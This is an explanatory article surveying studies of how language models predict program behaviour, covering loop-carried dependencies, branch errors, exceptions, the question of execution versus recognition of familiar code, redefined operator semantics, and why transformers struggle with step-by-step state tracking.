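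Loops can cause errors even when they are very short. Chang and Shirazi (2025), in *A Systematic Approach for Assessing Large Language Model's Test Case Generation Capability*, generated 786 small Python programs and asked three OpenAI models to write test cases for them. A test case pairs an input with the expected output, so a model that writes one must predict what the program returns. The loops made either three passes or a number of passes set by one of the inputs. These are the average shares of test cases with a wrong expected output:

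| Program structure | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequence | 20% | 10% | 17% |
| One branch | 20% | 2% | 6% |
| One loop | 50% | 27% | 60% |
| Nested loops | 83% | 51% | 36% |
| Loops in a row | 88% | 51% | 29% |

All three models did worse on every kind of loop than on a plain sequence or a single branch. The differences between kinds of loop are less reliable, because the set had only about 30 programs with a single loop and 30 with nested loops. For example, GPT-4o scored lower on single loops than on nested ones, which is probably due to chance.

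GPT-3.5 Turbo could work out that three passes of adding 10 make 30, but it went wrong when each pass also added a second variable, `y`. In one response, GPT-4o computed every pass correctly but gave a different number as the expected result. Chang and Shirazi suggest that the model may use separate mechanisms for arithmetic and for producing the expected output. A simpler possibility is that it wrote the expected result before working through the passes, and so couldn't use their results.

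### Why a dependency blocks parallel execution

Loop-carried dependencies also cause trouble in a different task, vectorization, which means rewriting a loop so that a processor can run several passes at once. Many processors can add or multiply eight numbers in a single instruction, which can make a loop several times faster. This loop can't be rewritten so directly:

```
for (i = 1; i < 4; i++) {
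    a[i] = a[i-1] + b[i];
}
```

Suppose `a` starts as 1, 0, 0, 0 and `b` is 0, 2, 3, 4:

| | a[1] | a[2] | a[3] |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass after another | 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| All passes at once | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 4 = 4 |

If the passes start together, the second one reads `a[1]` before the first has updated it, so it uses the old 0 instead of 3. The third pass makes the same kind of error.

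How much this matters depends on how many passes separate writing a value from reading it. If the loop read `a[i-2]`, two neighbouring passes could run at the same time. *GPU Acceleration and Portability of the TRIMEG Code for Gyrokinetic Plasma Simulations* (2026) explains this with a similar loop. Reading `a[i+1]` would be harmless as long as the processor read all the old values before writing any new ones.

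This loop can still be parallelized even with a distance of one, because it only computes running totals. Several processors could each add up one block of `b` and then add the totals of the blocks before it. But that is a different algorithm, and someone has to recognize that it applies.

GPT-4 often failed to handle these dependencies. In *LLM-Vectorizer*, Taneja, Laird and colleagues (2024) asked it to vectorize 149 short C loops from a compiler test suite, then compared the original and vectorized versions on random inputs. With up to 100 attempts per loop, GPT-4 produced a version that passed for 125 of them. The most common feature shared by the other 24 was a dependence between operations, often a loop-carried one.

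One of the loops adds 2 to `s` on each pass and then multiplies `b[i]` by `s`. Running eight passes at once therefore requires eight values of `s`, from 2 to 16 in steps of 2. GPT-4 first used 2 for all eight passes, then corrected this after receiving the expected and actual results.

Some rewrites that passed the random tests were still wrong. Taneja and colleagues checked the 125 that had passed with a tool that compares two programs mathematically over a limited number of loop iterations. It showed that 57 were equivalent to the original loops and 37 were wrong, and it was inconclusive for the other 31.

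A model can also fail to rewrite a loop it understands, because some loops have no simple parallel version. In *VecTrans*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3 on 51 loops that several compilers couldn't vectorize, taken from a later version of the same suite. The model rewrote 24 of them successfully with feedback from a compiler and from correctness checks.

Newer models do much better when they can test their work. Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues (2026), in *HPCAgent-Bench*, gave three open models 40 loops descended from this suite and let them submit trial versions to a scoring tool. On graphics processors, the models produced correct programs for 33 to 39 of the 40 loops. A correct program counted even if it was no faster than the original, so these totals don't show how many dependencies the models worked around.

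In one of the loops, each element depends on the element K places earlier, and K changes from test to test. Kimi-K2.7 split the loop into K separate chains, ran them in parallel, and applied the block method for running totals to each chain. Its version ran 34.6 times as fast as the baseline.

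## Where do models go wrong on branches?

In published tests on short programs, models from 2025 rarely misjudged a condition. Many of their failures came from missing answers, misread instructions or exceptions that the prompt hadn't mentioned. In real projects, where conditions are longer and often nested, the models got far fewer branches right.

### How one wrong branch spreads

When a model takes the wrong branch, it works through the wrong statements, whereas a wrong assignment may only put a wrong value into the program state. Either error spreads further if later conditions use the affected values.

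In the four-pass example, a wrong branch in the second pass leaves `s` 4 too high but doesn't affect the later branches. Those depend only on `i`, which has the same value whichever branch is taken.

Replacing the condition `i % 2 == 0` with `s <= 0` makes each branch depend on the running total. Suppose a model then reads `<=` as `<` in the second pass only, when `s` is 0:

| Pass | Correct branch | (i, s) afterwards | Branch with the misreading | (i, s) afterwards |
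|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `if` | (1, 0) | `if` | (1, 0) |
| 2 | `if` | (2, 2) | `else` | (2, -2) |
| 3 | `else` | (3, -1) | `if` | (3, 2) |
| 4 | `if` | (4, 5) | `else` | (4, -2) |

The model evaluates the third and fourth conditions correctly for the values it has, but those values are wrong, so it takes the wrong branch both times and answers -2 instead of 5.

A model can also take the right branch after making a mistake. If the model had computed `s` as 7 instead of 2 after the second pass, it would still have taken the right branch in the third, because both numbers are above 0. A correct branch is therefore only weak evidence that the model computed the values correctly.

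### Accuracy and the number of decisions

Spiess and colleagues measured how models' accuracy changes with the number of decisions in a run. They gave 14 models the CRUXEval functions, each with its original input and up to ten altered inputs. They generated the altered inputs automatically, using changes suited to each input's type.

A decision here is either a loop's check on whether to run another pass or one part of a condition. A loop containing `if x > 5 and y < 3` has three decisions per pass, so two passes make six. By this count, the four-pass example has eight decisions.

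| Decisions in the run | Mean accuracy | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 | 58.5% | 462 |
| 2–3 | 55.5% | 208 |
| 4 | 47.5% | 104 |
| 5 | 45.2% | 116 |
| 6–7 | 48.1% | 134 |
| 8–10 | 48.5% | 127 |
| 11–15 | 48.4% | 130 |
| 16–27 | 44.8% | 102 |
| 28–613 | 33.7% | 75 |

A program can appear in several rows because different inputs can take different paths through it. Most of the fall comes between three and four decisions and again above 27, with little change in between.

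Functions this short can reach dozens or hundreds of decisions only by looping, so the last row may reflect long loops more than difficult branches. The rows also contain different programs. Of the 14 models, 11 are open and have at most 14 billion parameters, so the averages mostly describe small models.

Overall, the number of decisions is only weakly related to whether a prediction is correct. If you pick one correct and one incorrect prediction at random, the correct one has fewer decisions about 56% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if there were no relationship.

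For Gemini 3 Pro, the figure is about 36%, so its correct predictions tended to involve more decisions than its incorrect ones. But it got 99.3% of 7,524 predictions right, which leaves only about 50 errors to compare. Programs this small are probably too easy for it to show whether extra decisions hurt its accuracy.

### Why GPT-5.2 fell on altered inputs

The three commercial models reacted very differently to changes in the inputs and the code:

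| | GPT-5 Nano | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort | Medium | None | High |
| Original inputs | 96.8% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Altered inputs | 96.6% | 79.6% | 99.4% |
| Programs with every input right | 82.8% | 56.1% | 97.2% |
| Restructured code | 87.9% | 76.4% | 95.8% |
| Renamed variables | 93.9% | 75.8% | 98.4% |

The restructured code gives the same results as the original. One change swaps the two blocks of an `if` statement and reverses its condition. In the four-pass example, that would give `if (i % 2 != 0) s -= ++i; else s += i++ * 2;`. Other changes turn `for` loops into `while` loops or add code that has no effect. The scores combine all these changes, so they don't show whether swapped branches were especially hard.

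Spiess and colleagues left the models on their default settings, because developers often do, but the default reasoning effort differs between models. It is "none" for GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*. It is medium for models released before GPT-5.1, including GPT-5 Nano, according to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, and high for Gemini 3, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*.

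The prompt also barred the models from outputting any extra information, so GPT-5.2 had to answer immediately. When reasoning is off, OpenAI's guide instead recommends asking the model to outline its steps.

The difference in reasoning effort probably explains why GPT-5.2 did worse than the much smaller GPT-5 Nano on altered inputs. Spiess and colleagues suggest instead that Nano may be a compressed version of GPT-5 and that compression made it more robust. Reasoning effort is a simpler explanation, and the study didn't control for it.

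Reasoning effort doesn't explain the whole fall, because GPT-5.2 also had reasoning off for the original inputs and got 99.1% of them right. It may have learned some of the answers in training. CRUXEval has been public since January 2024, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* reference page lists a knowledge cutoff of August 2025. The fall after renaming only the variables fits this explanation, since the new names leave the computation unchanged but make the text less familiar.

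### Exceptions as hidden branches

An exception is an error that interrupts a program's normal run. If `n` is a list of three items and `p` is 4, the Python expression `n[p]` raises an `IndexError`, and the program skips the rest of the function unless the function handles the error. The expression therefore works like a branch with no `if` to mark it. Many other ordinary operations can raise exceptions, such as `a + b` when `a` is a number and `b` is text.

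Some of the altered inputs made programs fail in this way, so Spiess and colleagues collected 834 of them into a separate test. The test includes 36 inputs that make a `while` loop run forever, which is a different kind of failure but also depends on a condition.

The original CRUXEval prompt asks for the function's output as a literal value and doesn't mention exceptions. The researchers tried two additions. One told the model to give the exception's type and message if the code raises one, with an example. The other told it to analyse the type and value of every variable. These are the shares of failing inputs for which each model named the right exception:

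| Prompt | GPT-5 Nano | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.0% | 14.8% | 48.6% |
| With type instruction | 73.5% | 15.6% | 81.9% |
| With exception instruction | 88.5% | 80.6% | 98.2% |
| With both | 89.9% | 81.3% | 98.9% |

Most of the failures of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro came from how the prompt was worded. Both models could usually identify the exception when the prompt allowed for one. Without that instruction, they often gave an ordinary value for a run that raised an exception instead, which is a problem for anyone using a model to debug code.

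The result also depended on the kind of exception. With the original prompt, GPT-5.2 identified 83% of missing dictionary keys, but only 5% of type errors and none of the infinite loops. Type errors were the most common exception in the test. Surprisingly, the exception instruction helped with them much more than the type instruction did.

Every input in this test fails, so a model that predicts exceptions too readily can still score well. *ThrowBench* (2025), an earlier benchmark for predicting exceptions, also includes programs that raise none. To check for false alarms, Spiess and colleagues tried the combined prompt on inputs that run normally. The prompt didn't hurt GPT-5 Nano or Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-5.2 fell from 99.1% to 76.2% on the original inputs and from 79.6% to 76.0% on the altered ones.

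False alarms explain only some of the new errors. GPT-5.2 wrongly predicted an exception in about 4% of the cases it had previously got right, and the researchers couldn't explain the rest. The new prompt also removed nearly all of the model's advantage on the original inputs. That could easily happen if GPT-5.2 had partly memorized the answers along with the usual wording, but the advantage should have survived if those inputs were simply easier.

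The researchers didn't test the exception instruction alone on inputs that run normally, so it isn't clear which addition made the results worse. Anyone adding either one to a prompt should test it on both working and failing code.

### Branches in real projects

Liu and colleagues also tested their ten models on branches and loops, using 100 of the easier problems and 100 of the harder ones from real projects. The models had to predict whether the program takes each branch, and to identify each loop's variable and the collection the loop runs over.

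| Average over ten models | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|
| Programs with every loop right | 41.1% | 20.2% |
| Share of loops right | 41.9% | 24.6% |
| Programs with every branch right | 71.5% | 22.9% |
| Share of branches right | 75.7% | 48.8% |

The harder programs have more branches, so a model has more chances to get one wrong. A model that gets each branch right 75% of the time, independently of the others, gets all of five branches right only 24% of the time. This accounts for some of the fall from 71.5% to 22.9%.

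But the share of individual branches that models got right also fell, to about the level of random guessing. Some answers were probably missing or unusable, since the weakest model got 23% of branches right, well below chance for a yes-or-no question. The highest share on the harder programs was 55%, for Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning on.

Across five pairs of models, those with reasoning on or set to high got every branch right in an average of 7.8 percentage points more programs than their counterparts, and every loop right in 5.9 points more. More than half of the branch gain came from one pair, the finished CWM model and a version from before its later training. The average branch gain across the other four pairs was 4.4 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gained nothing. The loop gain varied less, from 4.5 to 8.5 points across all the pairs.

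In one wrong output, Gemini 3 Pro misjudged a compound condition in a function from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. The function first checks its two inputs, `p` and `q`, with a condition that has four parts joined by `or`. The first two parts test whether `p` or `q` is infinite, and the last two test whether either is `nan` ("not a number"). If any part is true, the function returns `nan`. In the test, `p` was `nan` and `q` was 5, so the third part was true and the function returned `nan`. Gemini treated `nan` as finite and moved on without checking whether `p` was `nan`. It then found all the function's later conditions false and predicted that the function would return nothing.

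It is hard to say how common this is. Liu and colleagues put 811 of the wrong outputs in a group called "conditional statements", but they sorted failures by how complicated the program's conditions were, so a failure in that group may have nothing to do with a branch.

### Finding an input for the other branch

When programmers write tests, they often need to find an input that makes a particular branch run. In *The Path Not Taken*, Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on this skill, using 445 short Python programs. For each program, they asked which lines run for a given input and how to change that input so that a chosen branch runs when it didn't before. For the second question, any input that reached the branch counted as correct.

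Suppose the loop in the four-pass example stops at an input `n` instead of 4. If `n` is 1, the loop makes a single pass and takes the even branch, so `s -= ++i` never runs. If `n` is 2, a second pass takes the odd branch.

These are the first-attempt scores of the four commercial models, all from 2025. The first three columns cover 298 programs from CRUXEval, and the last three cover 47 from PythonSaga, a collection with deeper nesting and more recursion:

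| Model | Lines | New input | Both | Lines | New input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.9% | 94.3% | 87.6% | 59.6% | 91.5% | 55.3% |
| Grok 4 | 85.6% | 93.0% | 79.9% | 55.3% | 93.6% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 89.9% | 81.2% | 73.8% | 36.2% | 83.0% | 29.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4% | 72.1% | 51.0% | 6.4% | 57.4% | 4.3% |

On the more complex programs, the models had much more trouble listing the lines than finding a new input. The grading is probably one reason. Many inputs can reach a branch, but only one list of lines is correct, and a single extra line makes an answer wrong.

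Hasanov and colleagues argue that getting both questions right is a good sign that a model understands how a program runs. The scores don't support this well. If success on one question were unrelated to success on the other, Claude Sonnet 4 would get both right for 59.6% × 91.5% = 54.5% of the PythonSaga programs. It got 55.3%. The same calculation gives 30.0% for GPT-5 Mini, which got 29.8%. If both answers depended on a shared understanding of the program, the models should have got both right more often.

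The types of error may explain why the two scores are so loosely related. The researchers read the commercial models' reasoning and sorted their mistakes. Of 483 errors on the first question, only 4 were wrong judgements about a condition in a loop or branch. In 217 cases, the model listed a line that can't be executed, such as a bare `else:` in Python. Another 132 answers were empty or incomplete.

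On the second question, 8 of the 251 errors were wrong judgements about conditions. Another 120 were empty or incomplete answers, and 73 were answers in the wrong format. An empty answer can hide a reasoning mistake, so the number of branch errors may be higher. Still, the scores mostly reflect incomplete or badly formatted answers rather than the model's ability to evaluate a condition.

A model can understand a branch's condition and still misjudge whether an input meets it. One function counts how often a chosen letter occurs in a text. If the count is even, a loop removes every copy of the letter. Otherwise, the function clears the whole text. The original letter occurred zero times in "abbkebaniuuwrzvr", so the loop had nothing to remove. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly worked out that it needed a letter with an even count above zero. It chose "b", which it had counted four times, but "b"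 occurs three times, so the function clears the text instead. The letter "a", which the model had correctly counted twice, would have worked.

GPT-5 Mini and Grok 4 did better when Hasanov and colleagues removed the original input and asked only for an input that reaches the branch. On the 100 programs from a third collection, HumanEval, GPT-5 Mini's first-attempt score rose from 77% to 93%. The researchers attribute the improvement to the models no longer having to work out how a change to the input affects the run. But the grading already allowed models to ignore the original input, so the wording of the task may have made the original version harder.

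*Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* tests whether models can find an input that follows an entire path, satisfying every condition along the way. Accuracy dropped significantly when the researchers stopped marking each condition as true or false and the models had to infer each outcome from the next statement.

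## Do models execute the code or recognise it?

Models do both, and newer ones rely more on execution. Models from 2023 and 2024 often answered a slightly altered program as though it were the familiar original. Reasoning models from early 2025 rarely made this mistake on short programs. Most of the models tested since then still reverted to a symbol's usual meaning when the prompt gave it a new one, but working with redefined symbols is harder than running ordinary code.

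### What each account predicts

On one account, the model applies each statement's rule in turn and reads the answer off the last program state. On the other, it notices that the code resembles something common in its training data and recalls what such code returns. This function adds up the even numbers in a list:

```
def f(nums):
    total = 0
    for n in nums:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total = total + n
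    return total
```

For the list [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], both routes lead to 6, so a right answer can't tell them apart. A model can likewise write out a sorted list without simulating the sorting algorithm. The two accounts make different predictions once someone changes the code or its rules:

| Change | Correct answer | A model that recognises the code |
|---|---|---|
| `==` becomes `!=` | 9 | Answers 6, as for the familiar version |
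| `total` becomes `uoWIfiQc` | 6 | Does worse, because the code looks less familiar |
| The prompt says that `+` means subtraction | -6 | Answers 6 |

A model that executed the code perfectly would get all three right. But a model can make mistakes while executing code, so a wrong answer alone doesn't prove recognition. A model might also work through the program statement by statement but give every symbol its ordinary meaning. It would handle `!=` and the unusual variable name, but still answer 6 when `+` means subtraction.

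### Small changes that alter the answer

The best evidence that models have moved towards executing code comes from Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*. They had GPT-4o write 112 common list functions, such as sorting and searching. For comparison, they randomly generated 100 list programs in a small purpose-built language and translated them into Python, so these programs are very unlikely to appear in any model's training data.

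The researchers then changed one operator, number or keyword in each program. They kept only changes that gave a different output without causing an error, and chose the version that ran the most similar set of lines, so that it would be about as hard as the original. Their measure of recognition is how often a model gives the original program's output for the changed one:

| Model | Familiar, original | Familiar, changed | Gave the original's output | Random, original | Random, changed |
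|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B (2023) | 91.7% | 37.3% | 54.0% | 45.8% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 100% | 80.1% | 16.0% | 91.3% | 93.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B (2024) | 99.6% | 73.4% | 26.1% | 85.7% | 87.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 100% | 98.2% | 0.6% | 97.7% | 98.9% |
| QwQ 32B (2025) | 100% | 95.7% | 3.0% | 98.1% | 97.9% |
| o3-mini (2025) | 100% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 98.5% |

The middle column leaves out true-or-false outputs, where any wrong answer would match the original's.

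DeepSeek-Coder scored 91.7% on familiar code mostly by recognising it. When one symbol was changed, it gave the original program's answer more often than the correct one. The same kind of change didn't affect its accuracy on the random programs, so the change didn't make the programs harder.

The last three models, which are reasoning models, hardly ever gave the old answer, but they still recognised familiar code. Yang and colleagues showed o3-mini both versions of a familiar function, without telling it that one was an altered copy, and asked it to answer whichever it was more confident about. It picked the original 97.4% of the time, compared with about half the time on the random programs. It answered correctly whichever version it chose.

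Contest programs gave similar results. DeepSeek-Coder scored 46.8% on programs from before its training data ended and 34.5% on later ones, while o3-mini scored above 99% on both. GPT-4o fell only slightly, from 91.2% to 89.4%, but lost another ten points when the researchers altered the later programs. New contest problems contain many old patterns, so even recent code may still be familiar to a model.

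All of these programs are short, and a model that can execute code may still lose track of which step it is on in a long loop. The near-perfect scores are therefore compatible with the errors that much newer models make on loops of a thousand passes.

### Changes that leave the answer alone

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, took the opposite approach and changed how programs look without changing what they do. Applied to the even-number function, their five changes are:

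| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Rename a variable | `total` becomes `uoWIfiQc` |
| Mirror a comparison | `if 0 == n % 2` |
| Swap the `if` and `else` blocks | `if not n % 2 == 0`, with the blocks exchanged |
| Turn `for` into `while` | A counter `i` runs through the list, and each pass sets `n = nums[i]` |
| Unroll the loop | The loop stops one pass early, and a copy of its body handles the last number |

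The six open models tested had at most 8 billion parameters each, which was small even in May 2025. No single change to the programs lowered any model's accuracy by more than 8 percentage points, but the models got different programs right after each change. Qwen2.5-Coder was correct on 62% of the original contest programs, but it was correct on at least one version of 93.1% of them.

That second figure cannot fall as the number of versions grows, and some of the rise could come from randomness in the model's answers. A model that executes code unreliably would also make different mistakes on different versions. The result is strong evidence that these models were unreliable, but weaker evidence that they were recognising programs.

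The researchers also read the explanations that came with correct answers to the contest programs. For Llama 3.2, a general-purpose model with 3 billion parameters, 61% of the correct answers had flawed reasoning. The figure was 50% for Mistral, 16% for SemCoder and 13% for Qwen2.5-Coder.

Part of this difference may come from whether the models explain their answers before or after giving them. In the sample responses, Llama 3.2 states its answer and then explains it, so the explanation can't have produced the answer. Qwen2.5-Coder and SemCoder trace the code's execution before answering. A flawed explanation written after the answer shows that the model can't justify the answer, but it is little evidence of how the model reached it.

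In one response, SemCoder failed to recognise what a program did but still executed it correctly. The function finds the smallest sum of `n` different positive whole numbers, no two of which add up to a target. SemCoder described it as the sum of the first `n` positive whole numbers up to the target. It then stepped through the code, correctly stated that the loop never ran, and gave the right answer, 1. But it gave a wrong answer for the same program when the variable `arr` was renamed to `eAJMfVcq`.

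A later version of the study adds GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. These two had the best accuracy and the soundest reasoning, but Orvalho and Kwiatkowska report that the leading commercial models also had some of the largest drops on changed code, up to 70%. For Gemini 3, this is hard to reconcile with the study by Spiess and colleagues, in which Gemini 3 Pro lost only a few points on restructured code. GPT-5.2 lost much more in that study, but its reasoning was turned off.

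### Giving old symbols new meanings

Python lets a program swap the names of two built-in functions. After the line `len, print = print, len`, `print` measures length and `len` prints. In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) put such a line before each of 1,000 functions from GitHub. They then compared the probability each model assigned to the original function body, which the swap had made wrong, with the probability it assigned to a corrected one.

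Every model scored this way preferred the wrong version. In some families, including the first GPT-3 models, larger models preferred it more strongly. The researchers instead asked chat models to choose between the two versions. Anthropic's Claude models chose correctly 10% to 18% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did so less than 4% of the time. These results come from older models, and they concern choosing code rather than predicting what it does.

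Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, extended the idea to a whole language. Their benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, uses a small C-like language with whole numbers, `if`, `while` and little else. The prompt includes the language's complete rules in formal notation. This is the rule for addition:

```
     v3 = v1 + v2
----------------------
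 <v1 + v2, σ>  →  v3
```

The part below the line gives a step the program may take, and the part above gives the condition for taking it. The symbol σ is the program state. Once both sides of a sum are plain numbers, the program may replace the sum with their total.

Each rule covers one tiny step. If `x` is 5, the statement `x = x + 2` takes three of them:

| Step | Statement afterwards | Rules used | x |
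|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `x = 5 + 2` | Look up `x`; work on the left of the sum; work on the right of the assignment | 5 |
| 2 | `x = 7` | Add two numbers; work on the right of the assignment | 5 |
| 3 | Nothing left to run | Store the value | 7 |

One statement therefore takes six rule applications. The swapped version of the language changes the top line of the addition rule to `v3 = v1 - v2`. Step 2 then gives `x = 3`, and everything else works as before. This version also swaps `*` with `/`, `<` with `>`, `==` with `!=`, and "and" with "or". Another version replaces the operators and keywords with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which few texts use, so only the supplied rules define them.

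The researchers tested eleven models, all from 2025 or earlier. Most could match the formal rules to plain-English descriptions almost perfectly, so they could read the notation. These are the percentages of final states that six of the models predicted correctly:

| Model | Short, no rules given | Short, usual rules | Short, new symbols | Short, swapped | Long, usual rules | Long, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
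| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 99 | 100 | 98 | 69 | 39 |
| GPT-5 mini | 100 | 100 | 99 | 79 | 55 | 17 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 100 | 95 | 63 | – | – |
| QwQ 32B | 93 | 98 | 86 | 7 | 15 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 84 | 95 | 77 | 3 | – | – |
| GPT-4o mini, chain of thought | 68 | 65 | 27 | 3 | – | – |

The short programs were written by humans and have a median of 19 lines. The long ones were generated automatically and have a median of 794 lines, with `if` statements nested seven deep. Only the three best models were tested on the long programs.

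Thimmaiah and colleagues summarise their results this way: final-state accuracy reaches up to 90%, but falls by as much as 40 to 60 points when the rules change or the programs become more complex. Individual results vary far more. On the short programs, swapping the rules lowered QwQ's accuracy by 91 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by only one.

### Is this a fair test of execution?

Following swapped rules is harder than executing ordinary code, because the model has to suppress a meaning it has seen millions of times at every step. A human programmer would probably make mistakes too. So a model's failure to follow swapped rules doesn't show that it recognises whole programs instead of executing them.

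GPT-4o mini's results suggest that some models do execute the program, but with the usual meanings even when the rules are swapped. Under the usual rules, writing a chain of thought raised its score from 24% to 65%. Under the swapped rules, it scored 6% without a chain of thought and 3% with one, which is consistent with a model that works through the steps but still adds where it should subtract.

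The unfamiliar script is a better test of whether a model can follow supplied rules, because its letters have no familiar meaning that the model must suppress. GPT-5 mini scored 99% on it and o3-mini scored 95%. The models may have translated the letters back into ordinary operators first, but they would have needed to read the rules to do so.

How the researchers wrote the rules also mattered a great deal. When they repeated the tests with a coarser notation, in which each rule covers more of the work, QwQ's score on the swapped programs rose from 7% to 71%, so it could override the usual meanings on most of them. The 7% score probably reflects how QwQ used the original, longer list of rules more than any fixed inability.

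Unusual rules do occur in practice. Python, C++ and several other languages let programmers define what `+` does for their own types. Thimmaiah and colleagues give a Python class whose `+` subtracts, so that adding objects holding 10 and 3 gives 7. Such a definition is rare, though, and the usual meaning is right for most code.

### Reproducing the whole trace

In the hardest task in PLSemanticsBench, a model must write out the complete trace of a short program, with every rule and every state in order. A single mistake makes the answer wrong. Seven of the eleven models got none right, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 35%.

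That score was measured under altered rules. Under the usual rules, the same model got 99% of the final states right but only 32% of the traces, so conflicting meanings don't explain its low trace scores. The median trace has 20 steps, and a model that got each step right 94.5% of the time, independently of the others, would get all 20 right about 32% of the time.

A model must also give the right rule numbers in its traces, though it can run a program without them. In a separate task, models had to give only the rules, for programs whose state doesn't change until the last step. GPT-5 mini scored 80% on this task under the usual rules and 81% under the swapped ones, although the swap lowered its score on final states by 21 points. Finding the rule for `+` may only require matching the symbol, whereas computing the result requires applying the rule.

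*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026), an October follow-up, required much shorter answers from the models, which only had to say whether a program runs successfully and, if not, which rule it breaks. The researchers took 491 working programs and made five broken copies of each, with a `break` or `continue` outside any loop, a division by zero, a remainder operation with a zero divisor, or an undeclared variable. They tested only open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters.

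With the coarser notation, four model settings, all using reasoning or chain of thought, scored 99% on the human-written programs under the usual rules. Their scores fell by 18 to 22 points under the swapped rules. Missed divisions by zero could account for most of that drop. The swap exchanges `*` and `/`, so a division by zero now appears as, for example, `3045 * 0`, which is valid if `*` is read as multiplication. A sixth of the programs divide by zero, so missing all of them would lower a score by 16.7 points. In most of their errors, the three strongest models did label a broken program as valid.

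In this study, unfamiliar symbols lowered scores more than swapped ones did, by a median of 32 points against 19. PLSemanticsBench found the opposite. The likely reason for the difference is that two of the five errors depend on spotting `break` or `continue`, which the new symbols disguise but the swap leaves unchanged. The strongest model, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, lost more from the swap, as in PLSemanticsBench.

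Some failures were mostly clerical. In one five-line program, DeepSeek-Qwen correctly detected that the code took a remainder after division by zero, but it cited rule 24 instead of rule 23. Marinov and colleagues counted that as wrong, and PLSemanticsBench would mark a whole trace wrong for the same mistake. Its trace scores therefore understate how well models follow a program's execution.

### Compiler code and large steps

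Compilers translate a program into simpler instructions before producing machine code. For example, `x = x + 2` typically becomes three instructions that load `x`, add 2 and store the result. This translation removes most of the names and layout that make source code recognisable, so a model has fewer clues to what the program is for.

In *Can Large Language Models Understand Intermediate Representations?*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave five models 164 programs, each in C++ and in compiler code, and asked which test statements about them, such as "encoding TEST gives tgst", were true. GPT-4 judged every statement correctly for 118 programs in C++ but only 59 in compiler code. The tests were written for correct programs to pass, so a model could also score well by assuming that the statements are true.

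The models' written reasoning usually had five to seven large steps rather than one for each instruction. These included steps such as working out what the function is for, looking at the input, performing the operations and comparing the result with the test. The models skipped details within these steps. For example, one program removes strings of odd length from a list and sorts the rest, but the model left out the removal.

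In 35 of the 164 cases, GPT-4 guessed from the function's name or from the pattern of expected results. For example, it could infer from the name `maximum` that a function sorts a list and picks the largest items. GPT-4 and the other models in the study are now old, and newer ones may do this less.

A model can take large steps and still get the right answer. For the alternating text, it can replace the long loop with a formula, which works because the formula follows from the code. But a guess based on the name `maximum` is right only if the programmer chose the name well and made no mistakes, so it is least useful for finding bugs.

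## Why is step-by-step execution hard for a transformer?

A transformer, the type of network behind essentially all current language models, runs a fixed number of layers for each token, whereas a program can update its variables any number of times. If a model must answer without writing out intermediate steps, a long enough chain of updates will probably need more layers than it has. Writing out the steps removes this limit, but it uses more tokens, and every step is another chance to make a mistake. These constraints don't imply that a model will fail on a ten-line function.

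### A fixed number of layers

A transformer is a stack of layers. At each token, a layer uses a mechanism called attention to gather information from that token and the ones before it, then passes the result to the next layer. A small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 32 layers, and a larger one has 80.

Within a layer, a transformer processes all the tokens of a prompt at the same time. This makes training fast, but it means results can only pass from lower layers to higher ones. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, explain how this limits state tracking. Suppose layer 5 computes the program state after one statement. The state after the next statement depends on that result, so it can't be ready before layer 6. Each further update needs at least one more layer, and the network eventually runs out.

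A network can do better if it combines several updates into one. How much this helps depends on the updates.

### Sums and swaps

Additions are easy to combine because their order doesn't affect the result. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) note in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that a transformer could in theory add a list of numbers in parallel, so a loop with a thousand known increments doesn't need a thousand layers.

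Swaps are harder, because their order matters:

```
a, b, c, d, e = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5
a, c = c, a
c, e = e, c
b, d = d, b
a, e = e, a
```

| After | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Line 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Line 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Line 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Line 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Swapping lines 2 and 3 changes the final value of `a` from 1 to 3. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses similar code to illustrate the problem, and explains that attention can't combine a sequence of updates in a way that fully respects their order.

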